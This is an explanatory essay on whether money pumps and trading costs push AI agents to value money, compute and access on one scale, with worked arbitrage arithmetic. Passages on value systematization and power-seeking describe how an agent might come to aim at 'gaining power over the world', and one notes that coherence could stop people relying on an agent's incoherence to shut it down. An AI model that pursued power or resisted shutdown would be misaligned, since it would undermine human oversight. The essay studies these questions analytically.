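# How trading costs and limited trade affect whether AI agents come to value money, compute and access on one scale

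## The argument that trade pushes an agent toward one scale of value

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that uses resources to carry out a task over many steps. Suppose a firm gives an agent a market study to do, with $100 to buy data, 40 hours on the firm's processors, and a login to the customer database. These are money, compute and access, where access means permission to use a system, such as an account, a credential or a role. The agent will often have to choose between them. It can buy a cleaned dataset or use processor hours to clean a free one, and it can request a login to a second database or buy the same figures from a vendor.

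One way for an agent to choose among money, compute and access is to use exchange rates. The agent has a common valuation (also called a fungible valuation) when it compares all three by one set of mutually consistent rates, so that any two of the rates determine the third. For example, if an hour of compute is worth $2 and a day's login is worth $20, then a day's login is worth ten hours of compute.

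Another agent might have only a separate habit for each resource. It tops up the budget when the balance runs low, queues for processors when a job is slow, and requests a credential when a page fails to load. Such an agent could pursue all three resources vigorously without having an exchange rate between any two of them. If a task forced it to give up one for another, it would make some choice, but that choice would not constrain the next one.

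According to an argument much older than current AI, an agent without consistent exchange rates can lose resources for nothing, because someone can trade with it in a circle. Omohundro (2008) was early in applying the argument to AI in *The Basic AI Drives*, and claimed that self-improving systems will come to express their goals as utility functions, which give every outcome a number. Yudkowsky (2017) worked through the version about exchange rates in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, using fruit and hospital budgets as examples. If an agent loses enough through circular trades, the losses might push it toward valuing its resources on one scale. Any force of this kind, whether it comes from losses, training or reflection, is called a coherence pressure.

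### A money pump through three resources

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting point with less than it had. For example, an agent might learn its exchange rates in three different settings, and value an hour of compute at $2, a one-day database pass at ten hours of compute, and the same pass at $15. These rates are inconsistent, because ten hours of compute at $2 an hour would make the pass worth $20. In this example, trading is free and instant, and a counterparty (the person or machine on the other side of the trade) makes three offers.

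| Trade | Agent gives | Agent gets | Agent's own rate | Holdings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | $100, 40 hours, no pass |
| 1 | 9 hours | a pass | a pass is worth 10 hours | $100, 31 hours, one pass |
| 2 | the pass | $16 | a pass is worth $15 | $116, 31 hours, no pass |
| 3 | $17 | 9 hours | 9 hours are worth $18 | $99, 40 hours, no pass |

Each trade looks good to the agent at the rate it uses for that pair. The loss appears only when the last row is compared with the first, which shows that the agent still has 40 hours and no pass but has one dollar less. Repeating the cycle a hundred times would empty the budget. A greedier counterparty could take close to $5 per cycle by leaving the agent only pennies of advantage on each trade.

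The general test is to send one hour around the circle at the agent's own rates. One hour buys a tenth of a pass, a tenth of a pass fetches $1.50, and $1.50 buys three quarters of an hour:

(1/10) × 15 × (1/2) = 0.75

Under a common valuation, the product is exactly 1. If it is below 1, a counterparty profits by running the trades in this order, and if it is above 1, by running them in reverse. Without trading costs, any departure from 1 is therefore enough for a pump, but trading costs make small departures safe.

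The agent could make its rates consistent by valuing the pass at $20, the hour at $1.50, or the pass at seven and a half hours, so we can't tell from the arithmetic which rate is wrong. Yudkowsky makes the same point about someone with circular tastes in pizza toppings. There are six consistent ways to rank three toppings, and the person can avoid the pump by having any one of them.

An agent can lose resources by trading just two of them back and forth if the rate it accepts changes. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. A changing rate isn't always a mistake, though. An agent may reasonably pay more for an hour of compute on the night before a deadline than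 on the morning after. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a creature that values red balls more on Tuesdays, which is not incoherent if Tuesday balls really are a different good to it.

One objection is that a clever agent would foresee the circle. Gustafsson grants this for the simple version in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). An agent that knows all three offers in advance can work backward. It would accept the third trade, so accepting the second means ending with nine hours and a dollar less. It prefers the pass to that, so it stops after the first trade and loses nothing.

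But Gustafsson also builds a pump that works on agents with foresight, and it applies to the numbers here. The agent holds nine hours. The counterparty first offers to stop making offers if the agent pays $1, which would let it keep the hours. If the agent refuses, the counterparty will offer $16 for the hours, and if it refuses again, the counterparty will offer a pass for them. Reasoning backward, the agent would accept the pass at the last offer because it prefers ten hours to nine. At the middle offer, it would therefore be choosing between $16 and a pass it values at $15, so it would take the money. At the first offer, it is therefore choosing between $16 and nine hours less a dollar, which it values at $17. So it pays the dollar, although it could have kept the hours for free by refusing all three offers. Foresight alone is therefore not a general defense, at least against a counterparty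 that can arrange the offers this way.

### From a loss to a common valuation

None of this shows that any agent will change. The argument that a possible loss leads to a common valuation depends on five assumptions, and experiments or records could show any of them to be false.

1. The agent has inconsistent rates. An agent with steady rates, however odd, gives a counterparty nothing to pump. There is some reason to expect inconsistency in current systems: *Incoherent Values?* (2026) questions whether language models have coherent values at all, and in one model family the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored higher on coherence (74.3%) than GPT-5.4 (58.6%). Rates among money, compute and access need their own test.

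2. A counterparty notices and can act. In a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that adversaries have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take money from it. To run the circle above, an adversary would have to learn three rates, be able to supply and accept all three resources, and get the agent to keep trading. Less deliberate versions exist. Grace describes an assistant bot that agrees to a $5 weekly gym membership, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying an extra dollar a week for classes it can't attend, and the salesperson needed no theory of preferences.

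3. The loss recurs and is large enough to matter. A single lap costs the agent $1, or 1% of its starting budget, which a firm might never notice. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists a realistic chance of serious loss among the conditions for any change.

4. Something changes the agent in response. Grace names three routes: the agent reforms its own preferences, the process that produces the agent (design, training or selection) makes it more coherent, or coherent agents outcompete incoherent ones. Training would work here only if the losing trades happen during training and lower the score. Reform from within asks for more. The agent has to detect the problem, which is hard when the fault lies in a relation among three rates and no single rate looks wrong. It has to be able to alter its own preferences. And it has to want to, which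 AI Impacts doesn't take for granted: an agent could conclude that losing the dollar was fine, since it was the sum of three good trades.

5. The change produces a common valuation. An agent that keeps losing dollars could instead learn never to buy back what it has just sold, or to avoid that counterparty, or to ask a person before selling a credential. Any of these would stop the loss without giving it a consistent set of rates. Grace guesses that reform usually leaves an agent close to where it began but less conflicted, so that a creature that had wavered between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one settles on about twelve. That is plausible for an agent that reviews its preferences as a whole. It is less obviously right for one that training corrects a single bad trade at a time.

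The fifth assumption looks like the least secure, and people who state the argument briefly tend to omit it. The pressure could still be real even if all five assumptions hold only occasionally. AI Impacts concludes that agents generally have an incentive toward coherence, but says it may push "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

### Scattered habits and a general aim

The concern about a common valuation comes from a conjecture about how an AI system's values could change. Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a process in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest human example is the utilitarian, who begins with ordinary moral intuitions and ends up caring mainly about total welfare. In one of his AI examples, a system that values curiosity, gaining access to more tools and stockpiling resources might come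 to treat these as instances of "gaining power over the world".

Exchange rates could help fold an agent's separate habits of seeking money, compute and access into one aim. The three habits have no single quantity in common until the agent can convert any mixture of dollars, hours of compute and logins into one figure. Then "have more of this" is a short description that covers all three, and Ngo points to neural networks' known bias toward simple solutions as one reason training might favor such descriptions. A general aim of this kind worries people more than a habit of requesting logins does. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the argument from power-seeking, which holds that agents with a wide variety of goals would have reason to seek power and could disempower humanity in doing so.

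It is a further assumption that an agent with a common scale of value also has a common aim. Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who cares about saving lives and not about money. If Robert spends his budget to save as many lives as he can, he will still behave as if a life had a consistent price, say $500,000, because a dollar spent in one place can't be spent in another. Likewise, an agent could value compute, money and access on one scale in order to finish a market study, and want no more of any of them once it had finished. Yudkowsky says the theorem doesn't establish some separate thing called utility that an agent should pursue.

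Values can also get narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. In Ngo's example, a system learns to value acquiring resources in general, then is trained further in environments where money is the only resource. Acquiring money now earns as much reward as acquiring resources, and if money is the simpler goal, the broader value may disappear. So the range of resources in an agent's training could matter as much as the trades it makes there.

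Ngo concedes that the whole idea is speculative. A commenter on the post asked why an agent that ultimately values three things would rewrite itself to value a fourth. Ngo answered that scattered values leave many conflicts undefined, and that capable minds will probably have ways to find and fix the parts of their thinking that don't make sense. An agent with a budget, a quota and a login regularly faces such a conflict when it has to choose which to use up first. If Ngo is right, making that choice repeatedly could lead the agent to value all three on one scale, even if no counterparty ever cheated it.

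### Exploitable and exploited

The philosophical money-pump argument is about whether someone could exploit an agent, which discussions often confuse with whether anyone does. Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument as one showing that an otherwise rational agent would, in some possible situation, pay for what it could have kept for free. One such situation is enough to show that the agent's preferences are irrational, but it does not show how often the situation comes up. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's argument, objects that an agent open to exploitation in theory may not suffer much of it in practice.

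Omohundro addressed this gap. He argued that economic competition and natural selection can put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, but a self-improving AI that examines its own structure will consider every possible vulnerability and have an incentive to remove them all, if doing so doesn't take too many resources. On this view, an agent could become consistent without ever losing money. People disagree about whether it would have a reason to, and the answer depends on what the agent can see of its own preferences and how many resources it would need to repair them.

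An agent can also lose resources without anyone exploiting it. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay that disputes the mathematical backing for arguments of this type, uses "exploitation" only for cases where the agent's loss is someone else's gain. Omohundro's traveler, who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, drives in circles and wastes time and energy without any adversary. An agent that kept swapping compute for passes and passes for cash at ordinary listed prices could waste its budget in much the same way, while the sellers earned their margins without noticing the pattern.

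Pressure from actual losses therefore depends on trade exposure, meaning how often an agent trades with counterparties who could profit from its inconsistencies. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, whose hour of compute comes back as three quarters of an hour, buys compute from one vendor at a fixed price, can't resell it, and uses a login that belongs to its employer. Its exchange rates are just as inconsistent as before, but nobody can profit from the inconsistency.

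## How trading costs protect inconsistent valuations

Fees and delays can protect an agent from a money pump even when the agent is allowed to resell what it buys. A counterparty faces them on every trade, so it will run the cycle of trades only if it gains more from the agent's inconsistency than it loses to fees and delays. A conversion friction is any cost, delay, rule or lack of trust that hinders turning one resource into another. The safe band is the range of inconsistency that no counterparty can profit from after accounting for these frictions.

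### The size of the safe band

Suppose the agent from the earlier example now holds a one-day database pass and values it at $16 instead of $15. It still values an hour of compute at $2 and a pass at ten hours. These rates set the least it will accept per unit it gives up: half an hour of compute for a dollar, a tenth of a pass for an hour, and $16 for a pass. Let P be the product of the three amounts:

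P = (1/2) × (1/10) × 16 = 0.80

As before, when trading is free, any P below 1 lets a counterparty profit. Here each trip around the circle multiplies the counterparty's money by 1/P, or 1.25.

Now suppose that whatever the counterparty sends loses a fraction c on the way to the agent, perhaps because a marketplace takes a cut. If the counterparty sends s dollars, only s(1 − c) arrives, and the agent gives up passes in proportion to what arrives. The counterparty loses another fraction c when it sends the passes back, and again when it sends the hours. Each trade therefore multiplies its holdings by (1 − c) and divides them by the least the agent accepts. After three trades it has

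s(1 − c)³ / P

dollars, which is more than it started with only if P < (1 − c)³. The table follows a stake of $16 around the circle, treating a fraction of a pass as access for part of the day.

| | Free trading | c = 5% | c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives up, for the $16 sent | 1 pass | 0.95 pass | 0.90 pass |
| Agent gives up, for the passes sent | 10 hours | 9.03 hours | 8.10 hours |
| Agent gives up, for the hours sent | $20.00 | $17.15 | $14.58 |
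| Counterparty's profit | $4.00 | $1.15 | −$1.42 |
| P must be below | 1 | 0.857 | 0.729 |

The same agent, with P = 0.80, can therefore be exploited when each transfer loses 5% but not when each loses 10%. The break-even loss is about 7.2% per transfer. These percentages are illustrative, since real payment fees vary widely.

A counterparty could also trade around the circle in reverse. If the agent uses the same rate in both directions for each pair of resources, the reverse product is 1/P, and the safe band for P is from (1 − c)³ to 1/(1 − c)³. That is 0.857 to 1.166 when each trade loses 5%, and 0.729 to 1.372 when each loses 10%.

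A short circle of trades protects the agent less than a long one, because the exponent is the number of trades. Suppose an agent wavers over the price of compute in dollars, and a counterparty can exploit it by trading those two resources back and forth. At a 10% loss per trade, the threshold is then 0.9², or 0.81, and a product of 0.80 is no longer safe. An inconsistency that appears only across money, compute and access together is therefore harder to exploit than indecision about one price.

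If each trade has a different loss, the threshold is the product of the three (1 − c) terms, so a large enough loss on one trade can protect the agent by itself. For example, the agent with P = 0.80 is safe if money and compute move without loss but every transfer of access loses more than 20%.

### Costs that don't depend on the size of the trade

Some costs are the same for a small trade as for a large one, such as an identity check or the time a manager spends approving a transfer. Jouini, Kallal and Napp (2001), in *Arbitrage and viability in securities markets with fixed trading costs*, define fixed costs as those that stay bounded whatever the size of the transaction, and count lost opportunities among them. If one trip around the circle has a fixed cost F, the counterparty profits only if

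s((1 − c)³/P − 1) > F

With c = 5% and P = 0.80, the counterparty earns about 7 cents per dollar staked. If F is $0.30, it has to stake more than about $4.18 to make a profit.

Fixed costs therefore widen the safe band for agents that trade in small amounts. At a stake of $2, the agent is safe if P is at least 0.746. At $100, P must be at least 0.855, almost the same as without the fixed cost.

The counterparty could try to overcome the fixed cost by trading more at once. Brown and Zastawniak (2019), in *Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing under fixed and proportional transaction costs*, use this approach in their proof. When a stock's later selling price is sure to exceed today's buying price, the trader buys enough of it for the gain to cover the fixed costs of both trades. Their model has cash and one stock, and lets the trader take a position of any size. But an agent with a spending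 limit restricts how much the counterparty can trade with it. A $4 cap on each trade would keep the counterparty above from ever recovering its $0.30, provided that splitting a larger trade means paying the fixed cost again for each piece.

Fixed costs also remove chances to gain without risking a loss. In an example from Brown and Zastawniak, a stock that costs 1 will either rise to 2 or stay at 1. Without fees, a buyer might gain and can't lose. With a fixed fee, the buyer loses the fee if the price stays at 1. A counterparty faces the same risk when it isn't sure an agent will repeat yesterday's odd rate.

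The counterparty also pays a one-time cost to learn the agent's rates. If that cost is $50, and each $16 circle earns $0.85 after the fixed cost of $0.30, the counterparty needs 59 circles to recover it. But copies of one model may share the same rates, in which case the counterparty could spread the $50 over all of them.

### Circles with a missing trade

A conversion is one-way when a resource can be turned into another but not back, as when money buys compute that the vendor's terms forbid reselling. In the formula, a forbidden trade counts as a total loss, so c is 100% for that step. The threshold is a product that includes (1 − c), so it falls to zero. Because P is always above zero, no circle that needs the forbidden trade can be profitable, however inconsistent the agent's rates are.

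This only works if the circle needs that trade. In the pump above, the agent sells a pass for cash, gives up hours for a pass, and buys hours with cash. It never sells compute for cash, so banning that sale would leave the pump intact, while banning the sale of passes would stop it. An agent is fully protected if it can spend money on compute and access but can't trade either away. No conversion then leads back to money, so no money pump can run in either direction.

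Short selling is a similar case in finance. A short seller borrows an asset and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less. In *Limits of Arbitrage*, a survey of the theory, Gromb and Vayanos (2010) treat a ban on short selling as the extreme case of an infinite cost. In some of the models they survey, a ban stops pessimists from acting on their views, so prices reflect the opinions of the most optimistic investors. A strange valuation can therefore persist while the trade that would correct it is unavailable.

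### Premiums and refusals

An agent can create its own friction by demanding a premium on every swap, giving up a resource only for something it values at least a fraction m more highly. This multiplies each of the three amounts it will accept by (1 + m), so the product becomes P(1 + m)³. If trading is free, a premium of about 7.7% raises the product from 0.80 to 1 and stops the pump. If each transfer also loses 5%, a premium of just over 2.3% is enough.

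Currency dealers protect themselves in this way. *On the dual of the solvency cone* (Löhne and Rudloff, 2016) gives an example in which a euro costs 130 Nepalese rupees to buy and brings 110 when sold. Any value from 110 to 130 rupees is compatible with both prices, so the dealer can stay safe without settling on one value, and so can an agent with a premium.

An agent that refuses to swap things it cannot compare is the limiting case, since refusing is like demanding an infinite premium. If it cannot compare a login with cash and so never trades one for the other, no one can complete a circle of trades that includes that swap. The protection comes from the refusal, because an agent that has no exchange rate but accepts any offer could sell a login for $16 and buy it back for $17, losing $1.

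Both habits can make an agent miss useful trades. The agent with the 7.7% premium turns down every trade that would gain it less than 7.7%, and an agent that never sells access keeps passes it has no use for.

### No-arbitrage theory with trading costs

Economists have studied a more general version of this problem for decades. The fundamental theorem of asset pricing holds, roughly, that a market offers no arbitrage (riskless profit from inconsistent prices) if and only if some consistent set of prices fits all its assets. *The fundamental theorem of asset pricing under proportional transaction costs* (2007) credits Elyès Jouini and Hedi Kallal with the first version for trading costs proportional to the size of the trade, and the first for markets that restrict short selling.

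Trading costs make each asset's price higher for buyers than for sellers. Jouini and Kallal (1995), in *Martingale and Arbitrage in securities markets with transaction cost*, showed that such a market is free of arbitrage exactly when some price process between the two prices is a martingale under an equivalent probability measure. A martingale is a process whose expected future value equals its present value, and an equivalent measure changes the odds of events without making any possible event impossible. The theorem requires one consistent set of prices between the buying and selling prices, but the prices traders actually face can be much less consistent. Jouini (2000), in *Price functionals with bid–ask spreads*, points out that the theorem covers claims that pay out in cash.

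Cash settlement fits compute and access badly, because an agent may want to keep them. *Hedging and liquidation under transaction costs in currency markets* (Kabanov, 1999) models a closer match, a currency market where traders can hold their wealth in several currencies. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing under Proportional Transaction Costs in Finite Discrete Time* (Schachermayer, 2002) builds on this framework and counts each asset in physical units. Its model specifies how many units of each asset a trader must give up for one unit of every other. At any one moment, the trader can't gain something for nothing if the product of these numbers around every loop is at least 1. For a counterparty trading with the agent, each number is the least the agent accepts, divided by (1 − c) to cover the loss in transit. The product is P/(1 − c)³, and requiring it to be at least 1 gives the safe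 band again.

The theorem also implies that a counterparty loses on every trade with an agent inside the safe band, just as it would against an agent that had consistent valuations and charged a margin. At a 10% loss, for example, a pass can be valued at $17 and an hour at $1.85. The counterparty would then have to send $17.78 to get a pass, $1.89 worth of access to get an hour, and $1.03 worth of compute to get a dollar. At a 5% loss, no set of prices makes the counterparty lose on every trade, because an hour would have to be worth at least $1.90 and at most $1.77.

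So an inconsistent agent inside the band trades as if it had a common valuation, and many valuations would fit its behavior equally well. The agent loses nothing to counterparties, so such losses can't select one of these valuations.

Two lines of work on markets suggest that correction stops at the edge of the band. Obstfeld and Taylor (1997), in *Nonlinear Aspects of Goods-Market Arbitrage and Adjustment*, studied price differences between places and looked for "commodity points", thresholds inside which relative prices have no tendency to return to a central value. Their estimated thresholds were about the size of rough estimates of transport costs. Outside the thresholds, price gaps could halve in months, whereas other work had suggested years. *Optimal Fees for Liquidity Provision in Automated Market Makers* (2025) models an automated market maker, a program that quotes prices by formula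 and trades with anyone. In the model, competing arbitrageurs trade against the program only until its price reaches the boundary of the no-arbitrage region.

If losses corrected an agent's rates in the same way, then with a 5% loss per transfer they would raise P from 0.80 only to 0.857. The agent's rates would still be inconsistent, but it would no longer lose anything in circular trades because of that.

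The analogy is limited because Schachermayer's model assumes that traders can deal in any amount on known terms, with strictly proportional costs. An AI agent doesn't publish the least it will accept, and may not give the same answer twice. Both differences make a money pump harder to run than the theory implies.

### Why known mispricing can last

A circle of trades that is profitable on paper may still go unused. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that real arbitrage almost always needs capital and usually carries risk. In their example, futures contracts on the same German bonds sell for DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt must deposit DM6,500. If the Frankfurt price rises to DM250,000 before the two prices meet, the trader immediately owes another DM5,000. A trader who can't raise that money has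 to close the position at a loss, even though they were right about the prices.

In their formal model, arbitrageurs mostly invest other people's money. The investors don't understand the strategy, so they judge it by recent returns and withdraw funds after a loss, when the mispricing is largest. In one numerical case, an asset is worth 1 and growing pessimism among other traders drives its price down. The price would fall to 0.80 if arbitrageurs could keep their funds at the original level, but withdrawals push it down to about 0.76. The result assumes that arbitrageurs specialize in one market, have limited funds, and can't convince their investors that the opportunity is real. The arbitrageurs know the asset's true value from the start, so the result doesn't depend on doubt about it.

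A mispricing can last even when everyone can see it. Gromb and Vayanos describe how 3Com sold part of Palm, its handheld device subsidiary, to the public on March 2, 2000. Each 3Com share was due to bring its owner 1.525 Palm shares later that year, so it should have been worth at least as much as those shares. Palm closed at $95.06 on the first day, which put the minimum for 3Com at $145, but 3Com closed at $81.81. At those prices, the rest of 3Com was worth minus $22 billion. The anomaly lasted about two months because exploiting it required selling Palm short, which was expensive.

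Capital is a weaker obstacle for someone trying to pump an AI agent, at least when the stake is $16, and a small operator has no outside investors to scare off. Risk and time are more relevant here. In the example with a 5% loss, a $16 stake and a fixed cost of $0.30, a completed circle earns the counterparty $0.85. If the agent stops trading after selling the pass, and the pass expires before the counterparty can use or resell it, the counterparty loses $16.30. A 5% chance of that is enough to eliminate the expected profit. The agent might stop because its task ended, its operator stepped in, or an update changed its rates.

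### Cheaper trades, single bad trades and theft

The model so far treats c and F as constants, but trading costs tend to fall as payment systems improve and people find ways around obstacles. The agent with P = 0.80 becomes exploitable when the loss per transfer drops below 7.2%, even if nothing about the agent changes. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* documents a case from the stock market in which arbitrageurs with little capital spent heavily on identifying overvalued companies. They credibly revealed what they had found, which helped correct the prices, and they made money even where short selling was severely constrained. A counterparty that finds a way around an obstacle could likewise exploit an agent that the obstacle had protected for years.

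A counterparty may also profit from one bad trade by the agent, without completing a cycle of trades. If other buyers would pay $25 for the agent's pass, a counterparty can buy it from the agent for $16 plus costs and resell it to them. It pays the transfer cost to the agent once, so the cubed threshold doesn't apply. An agent with consistent valuations, such as $16 for the pass, $1.60 for the hour and ten hours for the pass, would lose just as much.

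Automated market makers lose money in this way whenever outside prices move and their own quotes go stale. Milionis, Moallemi and Roughgarden (2023), in *Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees*, worked out how much a fee protects them. In their model, an arriving arbitrageur finds a profitable trade a fraction

1 / (1 + γ√(2λ)/σ)

of the time, where γ is the fee, λ is how often arbitrageurs arrive, and σ is the volatility of the outside price. With a fee of 0.3%, a daily volatility of 5% and an arrival every 12 seconds, the fraction is about 12%. When fees are low and arrivals frequent, total arbitrage profit shrinks by roughly the same factor, so this small fee would prevent almost nine tenths of the losses. The model assumes that arbitrageurs trade for free on the outside market, and real costs there would protect the program further.

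In this model, the total loss falls when arbitrageurs arrive more often. They compete to take each opportunity while it is still small, so the fee uses up a larger share of the gain. With a fee in place and arrivals already frequent, four times as many arrivals would roughly halve the arbitrageurs' profit. The number of trades an agent makes is therefore a poor guide to how much it loses without also knowing how far its prices are from what others would pay.

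Losses from single bad trades could still lead an agent to a common valuation, because they push its rates toward market prices, which are usually close to consistent with one another. An agent that separately learned the market prices of compute and each kind of access would end up with rates that agree, even if nobody had ever traded with it in a circle. This requires each resource to have a market price, and a login to an employer's database may not have one.

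Theft bypasses prices. Someone who tricks an agent into revealing a credential gets access without giving anything in return, so no safe band applies and better exchange rates wouldn't help. Such losses give an agent reason to guard its credentials more carefully, but it can't learn from the losses how many hours of compute a credential is worth.

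## Whether an agent that is never exploited has reason to become consistent

An agent can have inconsistent exchange rates and lose nothing to a counterparty, either because its rates lie inside the safe band or because it buys everything at posted prices (fixed take-it-or-leave-it prices) and owns nothing it can resell. Whether such an agent has reason to make its rates consistent depends on what other benefits consistency would bring and what the agent would have to give up to achieve it.

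### What protection from money pumps is worth

An agent gets no practical benefit from protecting itself against a money pump that nobody will ever run, and few counterparties may be able to run one. If an agent trades a rare mineral at inconsistent rates, for example, only someone who knows those rates and has access to the mineral can exploit them.

To exploit an agent, the counterparty also needs some market power. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proved that in a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. This holds for a wide class of unusual preferences, even when consumers wrongly predict their own future choices. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) gives an example of a consumer who starts with three units of consumption for day one, two for day two and one for day three. On day one, she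 gives days two and three equal weight. On day two, she gives that day twice the weight of day three, a change she didn't foresee.

| Units for days one, two and three | One trader sets the terms | Traders compete |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day one | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day two | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader leaves her with less every day, and about 6% less in total. When traders compete, she still changes her mind and trades back, but the prices are good enough that she ends up where she began.

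Competition doesn't prevent every loss. In another of Laibson's examples, a consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units over three days and trades in a competitive market to 3, 2 and 1, which is worse by her standards on each day. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), which contains an earlier version of the theorem, found that with trading costs, exploitation is plausible only when agents mispredict their own behavior.

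For AI agents, compute is probably closer to the competitive case because many vendors sell it, while access to a particular database often has a single supplier. Laibson illustrates the difference with someone who values an apple at $10 million because they believe eating it will save their life. The mistake is harmless while shops charge everyone the same price for apples, but it becomes expensive if the person believes that only one farm's apples work and the farmer knows they believe it.

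Consistent agents can still lose to fraud, threats or people with better information. Laibson describes a printer that cost $29.99 and needed $2,400 of ink over four years, at 500 pages a month. Only 3% of printer buyers reported knowing the ink price per page when they bought. Consistent exchange rates wouldn't help a buyer who didn't know that price. Immunity to money pumps is therefore less valuable, because someone determined to profit from an agent can try another method when a money pump fails.

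An agent also can't rely on honest sellers to point out its mistakes. In Laibson's model, a firm that teaches customers about a rival's hidden fees doesn't win them over, because they then prefer to stay with the rival, avoid the fees and enjoy the low basic price that other customers' fees pay for.

### What consistency costs

Making an agent consistent takes effort that could improve it in other ways. Training it to compare vendors' prices, for example, might save its users more money.

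Consistency can also take a lot of computation. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents coherence theorems as one answer to why agents would behave like utility maximizers. It calls the assumption of unbounded compute a serious drawback, since exact maximization means searching an exponentially large space of possible histories. Valuing a few resources consistently takes much less computation. An agent could list a dollar value for each of 30 resources, and those values would set consistent exchange rates for all 435 pairs. But values depend on circumstances, so a fixed list would often be wrong even though it was consistent. For example, a database login is worth little once the agent has downloaded the data.

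The agent may also object to becoming consistent. If the agent from the first example trained a successor that consistently valued a pass at $20, the successor would pay $18 for one, which is $3 more than a pass is worth at the agent's present dollar rate. Any other way of becoming consistent would also override at least one of the rates the agent now acts on.

Some successful organizations tolerate inconsistency. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each director is consistent. Suppose Alice ranks staff first, processors second and data third. Bob ranks processors first, data second and staff third, and Carol ranks data first, staff second and processors third. The board then prefers processors to data, data to staff, and staff to processors, each by two votes to one. Democracies can also be inconsistent over time, as governments with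 different preferences replace one another. Companies and countries face strong competition, so either this inconsistency rarely does them much harm or their voting rules have benefits that outweigh the harm. The comparison with AI agents is loose, since a board may seldom encounter a cycle and its members can resolve one through discussion.

More capable agents won't necessarily be more consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) usually gave models each task at least 30 times and measured how much of their error came from variation between attempts rather than a steady tendency toward the same mistake. The share from variation rose with the length of the models' reasoning. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had a smaller share on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose. The models date from 2025, and the results don't measure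 exchange rates because the main tasks had correct answers. But they make it less safe to assume that a capable agent will apply one rate throughout a long task.

Given these costs, protection against money pumps alone is probably not enough reason for an agent to become fully consistent. It is more plausible that the risk of exploitation pushes agents toward consistency in the situations they meet often, and most strongly where someone is likely to exploit them. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) makes a related prediction about beliefs. A model trained against a betting opponent that can exploit only patterns up to some level of complexity should become coherent on new examples of those patterns, but not on patterns one level more complex. If exchange rates work the same way, an agent that learned not to lose by swapping two resources back and forth could remain inconsistent across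 three.

### Pumping a superintelligence

Most money pumps are contrived and unlikely to arise without an adversary, so skeptics often ask who would run one on a superintelligence. A superintelligence might face adversaries in financial markets or in negotiations with people, but avoiding losses there wouldn't necessarily make the rest of its preferences consistent.

A common reply is that nobody predicts perfect coherence, only enough coherence in practice that people can't, for example, rely on the agent's incoherence to shut it down. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* similarly argues that if a powerful machine makes circular choices only where avoiding them is too hard to compute, people won't be able to notice them either.

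This reply is reasonable, but it concerns what people can exploit, and an agent can be hard to exploit without valuing money, compute and access on one scale. Suppose an agent prefers 40 hours of compute to 39, but has no preference between a database login and either amount. Someone could offer it the login for its 40 hours, and then 39 hours for the login. If the agent accepts both trades, it loses an hour of compute.

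The agent can avoid this by never choosing something it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After trading 40 hours for the login, it would refuse to trade the login for 39. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, this rule protects it from any money pump that relies on options it can't compare, and never requires it to act against a preference.

Under this rule, however, the agent won't sell the login for fewer than 40 hours after the first swap, so it behaves as if the login were worth at least that much. Every choice it remembers can add another limit. An agent with a long memory could therefore come to act as though it had a nearly complete set of exchange rates, without ever being exploited. Those rates would depend partly on the order of the offers.

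### Estimating the pressure from exploitation

A rough estimate of the pressure multiplies three quantities:

expected loss per month = N × q × L

Here N is the number of trades the agent makes per month, q is the share in which the counterparty can exploit it, and L is its average loss in such a trade. Becoming consistent saves money only if these losses total more than C, the cost of becoming consistent, over the agent's working life.

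Suppose an agent makes 200 trades a month, one in a thousand is with a counterparty who can exploit it, and it loses an average of $1.50 in each of those. Its expected loss is 30 cents a month. If finding and fixing the inconsistency costs $300, the repair takes 1,000 months to pay for itself. But if 10,000 copies of the same model trade and lose money at these rates, together they lose $3,000 a month, and a single repair to the model pays for itself in about three days. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a widely used model could face much more pressure to become consistent than any one agent does.

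That pressure may not reach the developer, because users bear the losses. AI Impacts also doubts that an outsider with power over an agent, such as its creator, would care about coherence for its own sake. The creator would mainly want the agent to share the creator's preferences, which would make the agent only as consistent as the creator already was.

Because the three quantities multiply, the pressure disappears if any of them is zero. For money pumps, q is zero if an agent buys at posted prices and can't resell, however often it trades. The quantities also affect one another, since more people will try to exploit an agent if it is easy to take large sums from it.

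The loss from a single exploitation can be large. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers a predictor whose current valuations differ from those it should expect to have after learning more. The largest sure loss a bettor can impose on it is D/(1 + D) of the predictor's starting wealth, where D measures the distance between the two sets of valuations on a scale from 0 to 1. If D is 0.25, that is 20%. The result concerns predictions, not resources, but a 20% loss is far more than the $1 per lap in the first example.

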